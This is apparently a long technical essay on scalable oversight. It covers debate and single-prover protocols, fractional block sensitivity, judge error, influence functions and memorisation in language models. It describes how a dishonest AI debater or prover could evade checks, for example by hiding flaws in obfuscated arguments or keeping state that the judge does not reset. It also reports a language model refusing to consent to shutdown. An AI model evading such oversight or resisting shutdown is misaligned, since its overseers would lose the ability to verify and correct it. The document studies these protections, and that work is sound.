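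The payments depend on how well Bob's probabilities fit together. Suppose he gave the current claim a probability of p. Alice bets that p is too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0). She splits the claim, Bob gives probabilities for the parts, and a random draw from these probabilities turns each part into a yes or a no. An agreed rule for combining the parts then gives a result of 1 or 0 for the claim, and Bob pays Alice

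r<sup>k</sup> × a × (result − p),

where k is the number of rounds left. Since r is less than 1, the stakes rise from round to round. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the draw.

Suppose Alice's claim is false and she splits it into ten parts, only one of which is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 0.9 probability of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is probably off by only 0.1. If she splits that part into ten smaller ones, with any flaw again in only one that neither can identify, his next figure is probably off by about 0.01. She can't earn much by betting on such small errors.

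If the claim is true and Alice can answer every part of it correctly, Bob can't win by doubting everything. Alice keeps picking the part where his probability is furthest from the truth. Eventually, he either gives a wrong probability for an item that the judge decides, or switches to accurate probabilities that don't fit his earlier ones. By then the stakes are high enough to make up for anything Alice has lost.

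But this works only for some arguments. If a claim holds only when all ten of its parts do, Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that he doesn't know which. He then gives the claim no chance but each part a 90 per cent chance. If the claim is true, he is completely wrong about it but nearly right about each part, and he hasn't contradicted himself. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε when the answer to each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors coincide. For the claim with ten parts, the smallest possible ρ is 10. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round.

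The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability incorrectly. It used the probability of each part given the answers to other parts, whereas the July 2026 version uses the probability of each part alone. The difference matters because errors that are individually unlikely can still be coordinated, as in Bob's story about the ten parts. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake.

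The corrected protocol still has serious limits. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses. Each split can have only a few parts, because Bob needs a probability for every combination of answers, and while ten parts have 1,024 combinations, 99 papers have about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that for any Alice, there is a Bob who can keep her from gaining from false answers without needing much more computing power than she does. But constructing him requires the correct answers, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training would find him.

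### Measuring how easily a conclusion flips

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob now either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or draws one of her sub-claims at random, instead of estimating probabilities.

Suppose Alice says 66 of the 99 papers support the treatment. If most of the 99 don't, then at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. A paper drawn at random from the 66 therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26 per cent, of being one she is wrong about. Li and colleagues give the figure as one quarter, which holds for any number of papers if Alice says two thirds of them support the claim. But if she says only 50 of the 99 papers support the treatment, a single false entry could reverse the majority. One draw might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding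 it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

To measure this difference for any rule of combination, Li and colleagues use a quantity from the theory of computation. A *sensitive block* is a set of items such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w<sub>B</sub> of zero or more, so that for every item, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* is the largest total weight that is possible under this limit:

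fbs = max Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, where Σ<sub>B containing i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every item i.

The total is large when there are many ways to reverse the conclusion and they hardly overlap, because a decisive error could then be in any of many places. If the conclusion requires all 99 papers to be sound, each paper is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the fractional block sensitivity is 99. If the conclusion requires only a majority and 66 papers support it, the smallest sensitive blocks are sets of 17 supporting papers. When all these sets have equal weight, each supporting paper belongs to 17/66 of them, so their total weight can reach 66/17, or about 3.9.

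The fractional block sensitivity can also be calculated by assigning each item a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and making the sum of all the weights as small as possible. A standard theorem of linear programming guarantees that both calculations give the same number. For the 66 papers, each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get none, which again adds up to 66/17. Bob uses these weights to decide where to look.

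For a majority among many items, with a share f said to support the conclusion, the fractional block sensitivity is approximately

f / (f − ½).

| Share said to support the conclusion | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance that one draw finds a false entry, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | at least 44% |
| 66.7% | 4 | at least 25% |
| 60% | 6 | at least 17% |
| 51% | 51 | at least 2% |
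| 50.1% | 501 | at least 0.2% |

The formula can be very inaccurate when there are few items. For 50 papers out of 99, it gives 100 instead of the correct 50, because it assumes that reversing half a paper would be enough.

### The protocol and why it works

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining answers, the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on the fractional block sensitivity. Alice then states her answer, and the debate goes as follows:

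1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. If these answers don't lead to her answer for the current claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity for her answers. If it is greater than ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight t<sub>i</sub>. This becomes the current claim, and they return to step 1.
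4. After d levels, the judge decides the item they have reached. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer, and otherwise Bob wins.

An honest Alice always wins if she knows a sufficiently robust argument and can answer all its parts. If her answer to the current claim is false, correct answers to the sub-claims would lead to the opposite conclusion, so the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block. The weights in this block total at least 1, and all the weights total at most ρ, so Bob draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He then faces the same situation one level down. After d levels, he has caught Alice with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

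Suppose four levels each have a fractional block sensitivity of 4, and Alice supports each claim with 99 sub-claims. The full tree has 99<sup>4</sup> items, or about 96 million. A single debate has at least a 1 in 4<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 256, chance of exposing a false conclusion. Over 766 separate debates, Alice's chance of getting a false conclusion through all of them is below 5 per cent, and the judge decides only 766 items.

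The result depends heavily on how Alice divides the claim. In the halving game, a total is right only if both halves are, so each split has a fractional block sensitivity of 2. Twenty levels give 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, which matches the poor odds of a critic who guesses at every split. If Alice claims only that most of the registry's patients recovered and lists all million records on a single level, the value is 501.

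Bob needs only the combining rule and Alice's answers, not knowledge of which papers are sound, so Alice gains nothing by hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol also guarantees, for each individual question, that honest play is the best strategy for either debater, whatever the other does.

### The fewest questions that can be enough

Li and colleagues also proved that no cleverer method of questioning can do much better. They considered a judge who sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help her, and can choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Suppose that every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ when all the answers are correct, and that no question appears twice at the bottom of the tree. If the judge and Bob together want to be right with a probability of at least 1 − e, they must ask at least

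(1 − 2e) ρ<sup>d</sup>

questions. With ρ = 4, four levels and an error of at most 5 per cent, that is at least 231.

To see why, suppose someone knows how often the judge's method asks about each item, but not which items it will pick this time. If the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree is R, that person can find a sensitive block that receives, on average, at most 1/R of the judge's questions. Reversing the true answers throughout that block reverses the conclusion, but the judge can't notice unless she asks about an item in it. With m questions, the chance that she does is at most m/R. Li and colleagues then show that the sensitivities multiply from one level to the next, so R is at least ρ<sup>d</sup>.

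The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it does not rule out a short debate with a critic who has already read all 99 papers and could lead the judge straight to an error. It also assumes that asking for a verdict is the only way to learn about it. Li and colleagues think that methods that look inside the oracle are unlikely to work for human judgment, because someone would have to "read the code" behind it.

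### A single prover whom nobody trusts

Bob now only has to do a calculation and make a random draw, so a judge with a computer could do his task herself. Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, needs a second AI system to find the flaws. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They looked for protocols in which the judge questions a single prover she does not trust.

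Such protocols have long existed for ordinary computations. By a well-known theorem, a prover can convince a judge of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE, but even a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power has only a very small chance of convincing the judge of a false one. However, the judge needs a mathematical description of each step, and nobody has one for an expert's opinion of a paper. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol works for every computation with an oracle. If the oracle's answers follow no pattern and the conclusion depends on every one of them, the judge has to check them all.

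Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust conclusions*. A conclusion is ε-robust if it stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A majority of 66 out of 99 papers remains a majority after any 16 changes, so it is robust for ε = 0.16. An ε-robust conclusion has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, and the sensitivity can be lower because Bob concentrates on the items that matter.

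In one protocol, the prover lists every question the computation asks the oracle, along with a claimed answer, and sends the judge the root of a hash tree for this list. The prover also gives a short cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed conclusion. The judge then opens a few randomly chosen entries and answers those questions herself. If the prover says 66 of 99 papers support the treatment when most don't, at least 17 of the 99 entries are wrong, and 16 random checks will find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

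Checking a conclusion takes more work when later questions depend on earlier answers, for example when the verdict on one trial determines which follow-up study the judge should read. The cryptographic protocol still needs only about 1/ε questions, but a prover with enough computing power to break the cryptography could cheat. A second protocol is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the number of questions grows with the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues also describe a case where one question is enough, even for a fragile conclusion, because the oracle's answers follow a simple type of polynomial. One can convert a database to this form, but there is no obvious way to convert expert judgment.

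They suggest that many tasks could become robust through repetition, by rewording each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps if people make scattered mistakes, but much less against a prover who can choose where to lie. Suppose a conclusion requires all 99 papers to be sound, and 101 reviewers assess each one. The prover needs to falsify only 51 of the 9,999 verdicts, or about half a per cent, if all 51 are on the same paper.

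### Rewinding the prover

The prover has to commit to her list so that she can't adapt her answers to the judge's questions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues replace the hash tree with rewinding, which requires the judge to control the computer on which the prover runs. The judge saves the prover's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The prover doesn't know about the first question when she answers the second, so she has to answer as if the list had been fixed in advance. This fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the judge does not reset.

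Barnes and Christiano had used a similar idea in debate. They proposed saving a copy of a debater whenever it made a statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy would not know which part of the argument was now in dispute, so it could not choose a convenient meaning.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment, which takes only six pixels at a time as input. They gave it many random sets of six pixels from the same image and asked whether most of its verdicts favoured a particular digit. The number of sets ranged from 256 (2<sup>8</sup>) to about 67 million (2<sup>26</sup>). Regardless of the number of sets, the judge in the protocol typically needed about 76 verdicts from the classifier.

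The number stayed the same because the majorities were large. For a typical image, about 81 per cent of the verdicts favoured the right digit, so a false conclusion would have required wrong entries for about 31 per cent of the sets. The chance that 76 random checks would miss all the wrong entries is about 0.69<sup>76</sup>, or less than one in a trillion. Guan and colleagues had also chosen images with clear majorities. They took the first 50 for which a trial with 256 sets gave the right digit and at least an eighth of the verdicts could change without reversing the result.

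The savings in computing time were smaller. The judge's work was faster than a direct count only above about seven million sets, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count. But the experiment looked up the classifier's verdicts in a table, which takes almost no time. The judge would save far more time if each verdict required a day of an expert's work.

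Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for a plain majority, the judge could sample about as many sets herself without a prover. They say the protocol becomes necessary when a computation processes the verdicts further or uses them to choose later questions. It should also help with narrow majorities, for the same reason that a ballot-level comparison needs fewer ballots than polling. Once a prover has committed to a verdict on every record in the registry, about 1,500 draws, instead of 1.5 million, from the records marked as recovered are enough at a 5 per cent risk of error.

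### When the judge makes mistakes

All these protocols treat the oracle's answer as the truth. An expert who assesses papers will sometimes be wrong, and what happens then depends on whether her mistakes favour one side. Suppose that she misjudges a fraction e of the supporting papers and the same fraction of the others. If a share f of the papers really support the treatment, she will count a share f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e as supporting it. The margin she sees is

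(1 − 2e) × the true margin.

If a reader misjudges one paper in ten, the margin shrinks by a fifth, but the majority stays on the same side as long as the error rate is below one half. At one error in ten, someone who estimates the majority by sampling would need a little over one and a half times as many papers as they would if every judgment were correct.

Mistakes in one direction are much more dangerous. Suppose that 50.3 per cent of a large number of items support a conclusion. If the judge misreads 1 per cent of these as opposing it and makes no other mistakes, she will count only 49.8 per cent as supporting it and wrongly conclude that they are not a majority. Misreading 0.6 per cent of the supporting items would be enough to cause this error. If two-thirds of the items supported the conclusion, she would have to misread a quarter of the supporting items.

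Each threshold is one divided by the fractional block sensitivity, which is about 168 for a majority of 50.3 per cent and 4 for a majority of two thirds. So the fractional block sensitivity determines both how many items a judge must check and how accurate her verdicts must be. Li and colleagues argue on similar grounds that we should distrust any argument that relies on imprecise human judgments and would fail if a few of them changed. This seems right, although it means giving up on some true conclusions. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a treatment, then most do, but nobody should be confident of that unless the verdicts on individual papers are almost free of error.

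Occasional mistakes also cause trouble when the judge relies on many short debates. In the example with four levels and 766 debates, a dishonest Alice might lose only about three because of her false answers. If the judge misreads one item in a hundred at random, an honest Alice will lose about eight debates and a dishonest one about eleven, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. But the judge can ask other experts to recheck the few items on which Alice lost, which would clear an honest Alice if the experts don't share the judge's mistakes. They may share them, though. In Kohli's test, the agreement of nine language models was worth only about two independent votes.

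If the judge consistently misjudges a certain kind of paper, a debate can at best establish the conclusion that her own verdicts would support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human errors among the problems they have not solved. In the physics debates, some of the honest arguments also often required the judge to be at least 99 per cent confident about single items to favour the right side, a demand that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

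### What the debate experiments tested

The physics debates did not test diffuse support. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 parts with less than half of the tree complete, but a mistake in any one of many parts could have undermined the conclusion. In the 2018 experiment with digits, six well-chosen pixels were usually enough. The rewinding experiment did add up many weak verdicts, but it had no debaters and used only images with clear majorities.

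Other researchers have had language models debate with weaker models or people as judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see the results as positive signs that debate leads to more accurate judgments on standard datasets. These results would be evidence about diffuse support only if a few quotations could not settle the questions. A more direct test would give the debaters a large collection of documents in which a known majority supports one answer, then gradually reduce that majority from 80 to 51 per cent. If the theory is right, the number of debates needed for a reliable verdict should rise steeply as the majority shrinks.

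Even a successful test of this kind would cover only conclusions for which someone can build a tree. Barnes and Christiano noticed that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked in many earlier problems rather than because she derived it from simpler principles. A model that has learned from millions of examples may likewise give the right answer but be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument against that answer, because the argument's steps don't match the concepts the model has learned.

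## Tracing a learned judgment to its training data

Even when nobody can write out an argument for a model's verdict, someone might be able to list the training examples that produced it. If the X-ray program outputs "probably malignant" because of a few earlier X-rays, a doctor who could see those X-rays could assess each one. Whether this helps depends on how many examples produced the verdict and whether anyone can identify them.

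### When a verdict is a sum over examples

Kernel methods are the simplest case, because they compute every prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples. A *kernel* is a function k that measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = a<sub>1</sub>k(x<sub>1</sub>, x) + … + a<sub>n</sub>k(x<sub>n</sub>, x),

where x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> are the training examples and training determines their weights a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub>.

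Suppose a program has learned from only three X-rays. One shows a benign spot 10 mm across, labelled −1, and the others show malignant spots of 20 and 30 mm, labelled +1. The similarity of two spots is 1 if they are the same size, and it halves with every 10 mm of difference. The weights −2, 5/3 and 2/3 make the formula return the right label for all three X-rays. A new spot of 40 mm has similarities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 to them, so its score is

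−2 × 1/8 + 5/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/2 = −0.25 + 0.42 + 0.33 = 0.5.

The score is positive, so the program classes the spot as malignant. A judge can check each term. If there were three million terms, she could check their sum by splitting it, as with the registry's total.

The sum describes the calculation correctly, but she can't tell from a term what the score would have been without that example. If we remove the 10 mm spot and recalculate the weights, the other two weights both become 2/3, and the score is still 0.5. Removing only the 20 mm spot doesn't change the score either, but removing only the 30 mm spot lowers it to 0.25.

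### Estimating the effect of one example

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every example would take one training run per example, which is infeasible for a large language model. *Influence functions*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect without retraining. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

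Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on a training example z, which measures how badly it predicts z. Let f(θ) be the output we want to explain, such as the log-probability of a response. The *influence* of z on f is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z, θ).

Dividing this by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of z.

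The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the rate at which the loss on z changes with each parameter, so its negative is the direction in which training on z moves the parameters. The Hessian H measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by H<sup>−1</sup> shrinks the movement in sharply curved directions, where it would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and leaves it much larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient ∇f(θ) then converts this parameter change into a change in the output.

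The formula is very accurate for simple models. Suppose the "model" is the average stay of 1,000 patients, which is nine days, and its loss for each patient is half the squared difference between the average and that patient's stay. If we add a patient who stayed 29 days, the formula predicts that the average will rise by 20/1,000, or 0.02 days, while the exact rise is 20/1,001.

Neural networks are much harder. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Many settings of the parameters may also fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with a related matrix whose curvature is never negative. They also added a small constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping, so that flat directions would not produce enormous influences.

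The matrix is also far too large to compute. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the matrix has a trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues treated the layers as independent. Within each layer, they assumed the inputs were independent of the gradients at the outputs, which let them replace the trillion entries with two tables of a million entries each. They corrected the estimated curvature along each of the layer's main directions. This method, called EK-FAC, ignores the parts of the model that let it use information from other words when processing a word. They could also search only a fraction of the training text.

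These changes also alter what the estimate predicts. It now predicts how the finished model would change if someone made it fit one passage slightly better while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to what they were, rather than what would result from training again. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against this kind of change, not against retraining.

### Removing examples until the verdict changes

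Retraining is feasible for small models. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 networks on random halves of a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object. They recorded how strongly each network favoured the right label for each test photograph. For each test photograph, they then fitted a formula that assigns a number to every training photograph and adds up the numbers for the photographs that a network was trained on.

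These sums had a correlation above 0.99 with the average result of training on new random halves of the data. So although training a network is complicated, its average result in this setting was close to a sum with one term per training example.

For each of 300 test photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used the totals to search for the smallest set of training photographs whose removal would make networks misclassify it on average. For about half of them, removing 250 or fewer training photographs (half a per cent of the collection) was enough. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Mislabeling training photographs was even more effective, and for half of the test photographs, 35 wrong labels were enough to change the classification.

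Anyone with the training data can check such a set, however it was found, by retraining the model without it. Ilyas and colleagues did this and confirmed that their set was large enough in over 90 per cent of cases. But a failed search doesn't show that no small set exists, just as a compressor's failure to shrink a file doesn't show that the file has no shorter description.

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) suggests that people could use these sets to contest a model's decisions. A loan applicant, for example, might object to a refusal that depended on a dozen doubtful records. The sets are less useful to someone who wants a reason to believe a model's verdict. If removing 40 photographs makes networks misclassify a picture of a ship, those 40 were necessary for classifying it correctly, given the rest of the collection. But a network trained on those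 40 alone would hardly learn to recognise ships, because it also needs the other 49,960 to learn what distinguishes ships from aeroplanes and lorries.

### Facts and reasoning in language models

Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models was concentrated, but still spread over many passages. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1 per cent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of all positive influence on each response they examined. That 1 per cent is still 10,000 passages to read for every million searched. The researchers warned that this measure is crude and may understate the concentration, because it counts many small positive influences that negative ones would cancel.

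The size of the individual influences also suggests that each response had many sources. On their scale, an influence of 1 means that another copy of the passage would make the whole response about 2.7 times as probable. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1 for the eight responses they charted. A specific response of several sentences starts out extremely improbable, and a passage with an influence of 0.1 makes it only about 11 per cent more probable.

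Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether this depends on the question. They took two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked five million training documents by their influence on each model's answers. Half of the 80 questions for each model were factual, such as which mountain is the tallest. The rest required simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

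The answer to a factual question was among the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7 per cent and zero, although many of the intermediate answers occurred elsewhere in the five million documents. The influential documents for these questions often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or code for finding slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, which was not true of most factual questions.

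In the larger model, the top documents held a somewhat greater share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, which is evidence against the view that facts come from a few documents and reasoning from many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, although they also consider that the result may be noise. The five million documents were also only a small sample of the training data, so the sample may have missed the most influential ones. There is stronger evidence that the documents behind a mathematical answer rarely state that answer, so quoting them would not prove it.

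### Testing the estimates by retraining

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways to test these methods. Researchers can train models on random subsets of the data and compare the results with a method's predictions, or check whether the method ranks known supporting examples first. Estimates for large models have often done poorly. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies found that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually removing or reweighting the data.

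Much of the error came from the approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom (*MAGIC*, 2025) avoided them by calculating how a small change in each example's weight would carry through every step of training. They removed random 1 per cent subsets of the training data, retrained the models, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for a two-billion-parameter language model that they trained to follow instructions, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

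Ilyas and Engstrom also estimate something different. Networks trained on the same data can differ because each run starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, so the 2022 formulas predict an average over many possible networks. MAGIC fixes the starting point and the order to predict how one particular model would have turned out, which a judge needs if she has that model's verdict.

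*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation lets researchers predict the effect of removing any subset of examples by adding up those examples' influences. This works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights, and many standard training methods have to be modified to meet this condition. Accurate predictions for random 1 per cent removals don't guarantee accurate predictions when someone chooses which examples to remove, or removes half of them.

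Measuring the true effect of a single example takes many training runs, even for a small language model, because random differences between runs can easily hide the effect. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 examples one at a time and repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points, which took 2,550 training runs.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the passages with the highest influence contain what the model learned. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated certain facts. They then checked whether influence estimates for what only the original model had learned pointed to the removed sentences.

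For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences had the right grammatical pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent did, whereas an ordinary keyword search found the right pattern every time. Some of the sentences without the pattern still seemed relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" also shows that "boy" goes with a masculine pronoun.

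The results for facts were worse. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the top ten sentences named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66 per cent named only one. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that attribution is meant to find causes, not similar wording, so a sentence that mentions only Paris could have helped. But that sentence would be of little use to a judge who wants a citation for the claim that Paris is in France.

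Retraining also showed that a model could get some facts right without the sentences that stated them. The Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the well-documented facts right, and the model trained without the supporting sentences got only 261 of these wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may have missed some sentences, and earlier research suggests that models can infer facts from related ones or from how common each answer is. The questions were multiple choice, which makes such inferences easier.

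### Facts that a model has to memorise

A model can't guess a stranger's birthday in this way. The date doesn't follow from other people's birthdays, just as an entry in an incompressible string doesn't follow from the other entries, so the model has to memorize it. But one good document is enough to support the date, and a judge can check that document in a minute.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how far a model memorises the label of an example as

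P(right label after training on all the data) − P(right label after training without this example).

This figure is about 0.99 if a model gives someone's birthday correctly 99 per cent of the time when its training data include the one document that states it, and otherwise guesses among 365 days.

Feldman used the definition to explain why successful models memorise so much, including examples that look useless. A collection of bird pictures, for instance, shows a few common species repeatedly and many rare species only once or twice. When a species appears only once, there is no way to tell from the data whether it is moderately rare, and likely to turn up again, or so rare that it never will. A model that ignored all these examples would make errors on the species that do return, so the best strategy is to memorise them all, in some cases even those with wrong labels.

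In one of Feldman's numerical examples, a model sees 50,000 items drawn from 50,000 possible kinds, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the items are the only ones of their kind, and a model that does not fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text have supported the theory, but adds that it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions hold for more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of familiar parts.

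A model's size limits how many facts it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it took 704 bits to write down. They counted how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the sequences. As they added more sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the size of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

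Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 when models memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports up to 2 bits per parameter, as a lower bound, for small sets of parameters added to existing models. At eight and a half bits each, a million birthdays would take up about 2.4 million parameters at the highest of these rates and 11 million at the lowest, a tiny fraction of a modern language model's parameters in either case.

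Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have memorised more than a small part of its training data.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they had little capacity left to memorise more. When trained on more text, they memorised less of each passage and began to get better at predicting new text. With enough text, they could complete passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen. So if a model reproduces a sentence from a document, that alone doesn't show it learned the sentence there.

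### Judgments that no citation supports

A model's judgment of literary style or its diagnosis from an X-ray may rest mostly on patterns learned from very many examples. If a million examples contributed equally to a verdict, any hundred of them would account for only 0.01 per cent of its support. Reading those hundred would do little to check the verdict, just as reading a hundred of the registry's million records would do little to check that 501,000 of them show a recovery.

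Not every judgment is necessarily like this. Recognising a ship is also a judgment, and in the experiments on photographs, removing a few dozen examples sometimes changed the verdict. Feldman's argument suggests that unusual cases may depend on one or two similar ones. An X-ray program might therefore diagnose a common disease from patterns shared by thousands of images, and a rare one largely from a single patient. Researchers would have to measure this separately for each verdict, and these experiments did not measure it for diagnosis or style.

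A judge can still learn a great deal from a good trace. If it leads to one document that states a birthday, she can check the document. If it leads to an X-ray with the wrong label, she has a reason to doubt the verdict. Ilyas and colleagues used their method to find test photographs with near-copies in the training data, and a right answer on one of these is weak evidence of how the model will do on new photographs. But all the X-rays in a trace may have correct labels even if the collection they came from was badly selected.

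The trace may be wrong too. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on influence estimates could lead people to blame or pay the wrong sources. If the budget allows, a judge should ask for the model to be retrained without the examples in question.

Even a perfect trace would show only which data influenced the model, not whether those data justify its conclusion. Grosse and colleagues traced a response in which an AI assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". For the model with 52 billion, the most influential passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave behind the ship's computer, Hal. The scene helps explain why a language model might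 produce such a response, but a novel is not evidence that a program enjoys anything.

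## Writing a learned judgment down in words

A doctor who has read thousands of X-rays can teach a student partly in words, for example by saying that a spot with ragged edges is more worrying than a smooth one. If someone could put what a trained model has learned into words, a judge could assess the statement itself, without tracing the model's verdict to its training data. It is hard to find those words and to know how much of the model's skill they leave out.

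### Searching for the best text

In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed a way to condense a file of billions of past questions and outcomes into the few pages that would most help people forecast new ones. He called it *learning the prior*, and Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him, calls it *imitative generalisation*.

Let Z be a candidate text. It might contain some rules for extending trends, a few background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

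log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over the past cases, each with a question x and an outcome y. Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the text before they see any data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give the outcome if they took the text as true. With the sign reversed, this is the length of a two-part description, except that people do the decoding.

A person judges either how plausible the text is or what it implies about a single case, and doesn't have to read the file to do so. The search needs far more of these judgments than people could supply, so models learn to imitate them. Once the search has produced a final text, people use it to forecast a random sample of the new cases, and another model learns to imitate those forecasts and forecasts the rest. That model only has to forecast cases like the ones in the sample, because people have already used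 the text to generalize from old cases to new ones.

A learner's prior is its preference, before it sees any data, for some rules over others. The prior determines which rule the learner picks when many fit the same past cases. Christiano wanted the prior to come from people's sense of what is plausible rather than from the way a network is trained.

A text scores well under this method only if people who rely on it would have predicted the past outcomes. This differs from asking a model to explain its verdicts, because a fluent explanation may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

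### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example is a program that identifies dog breeds. In the labelled photographs, every husky stands on snow, but some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any picture with a white lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs, and a network may well learn the second, which fails when the husky is on grass.

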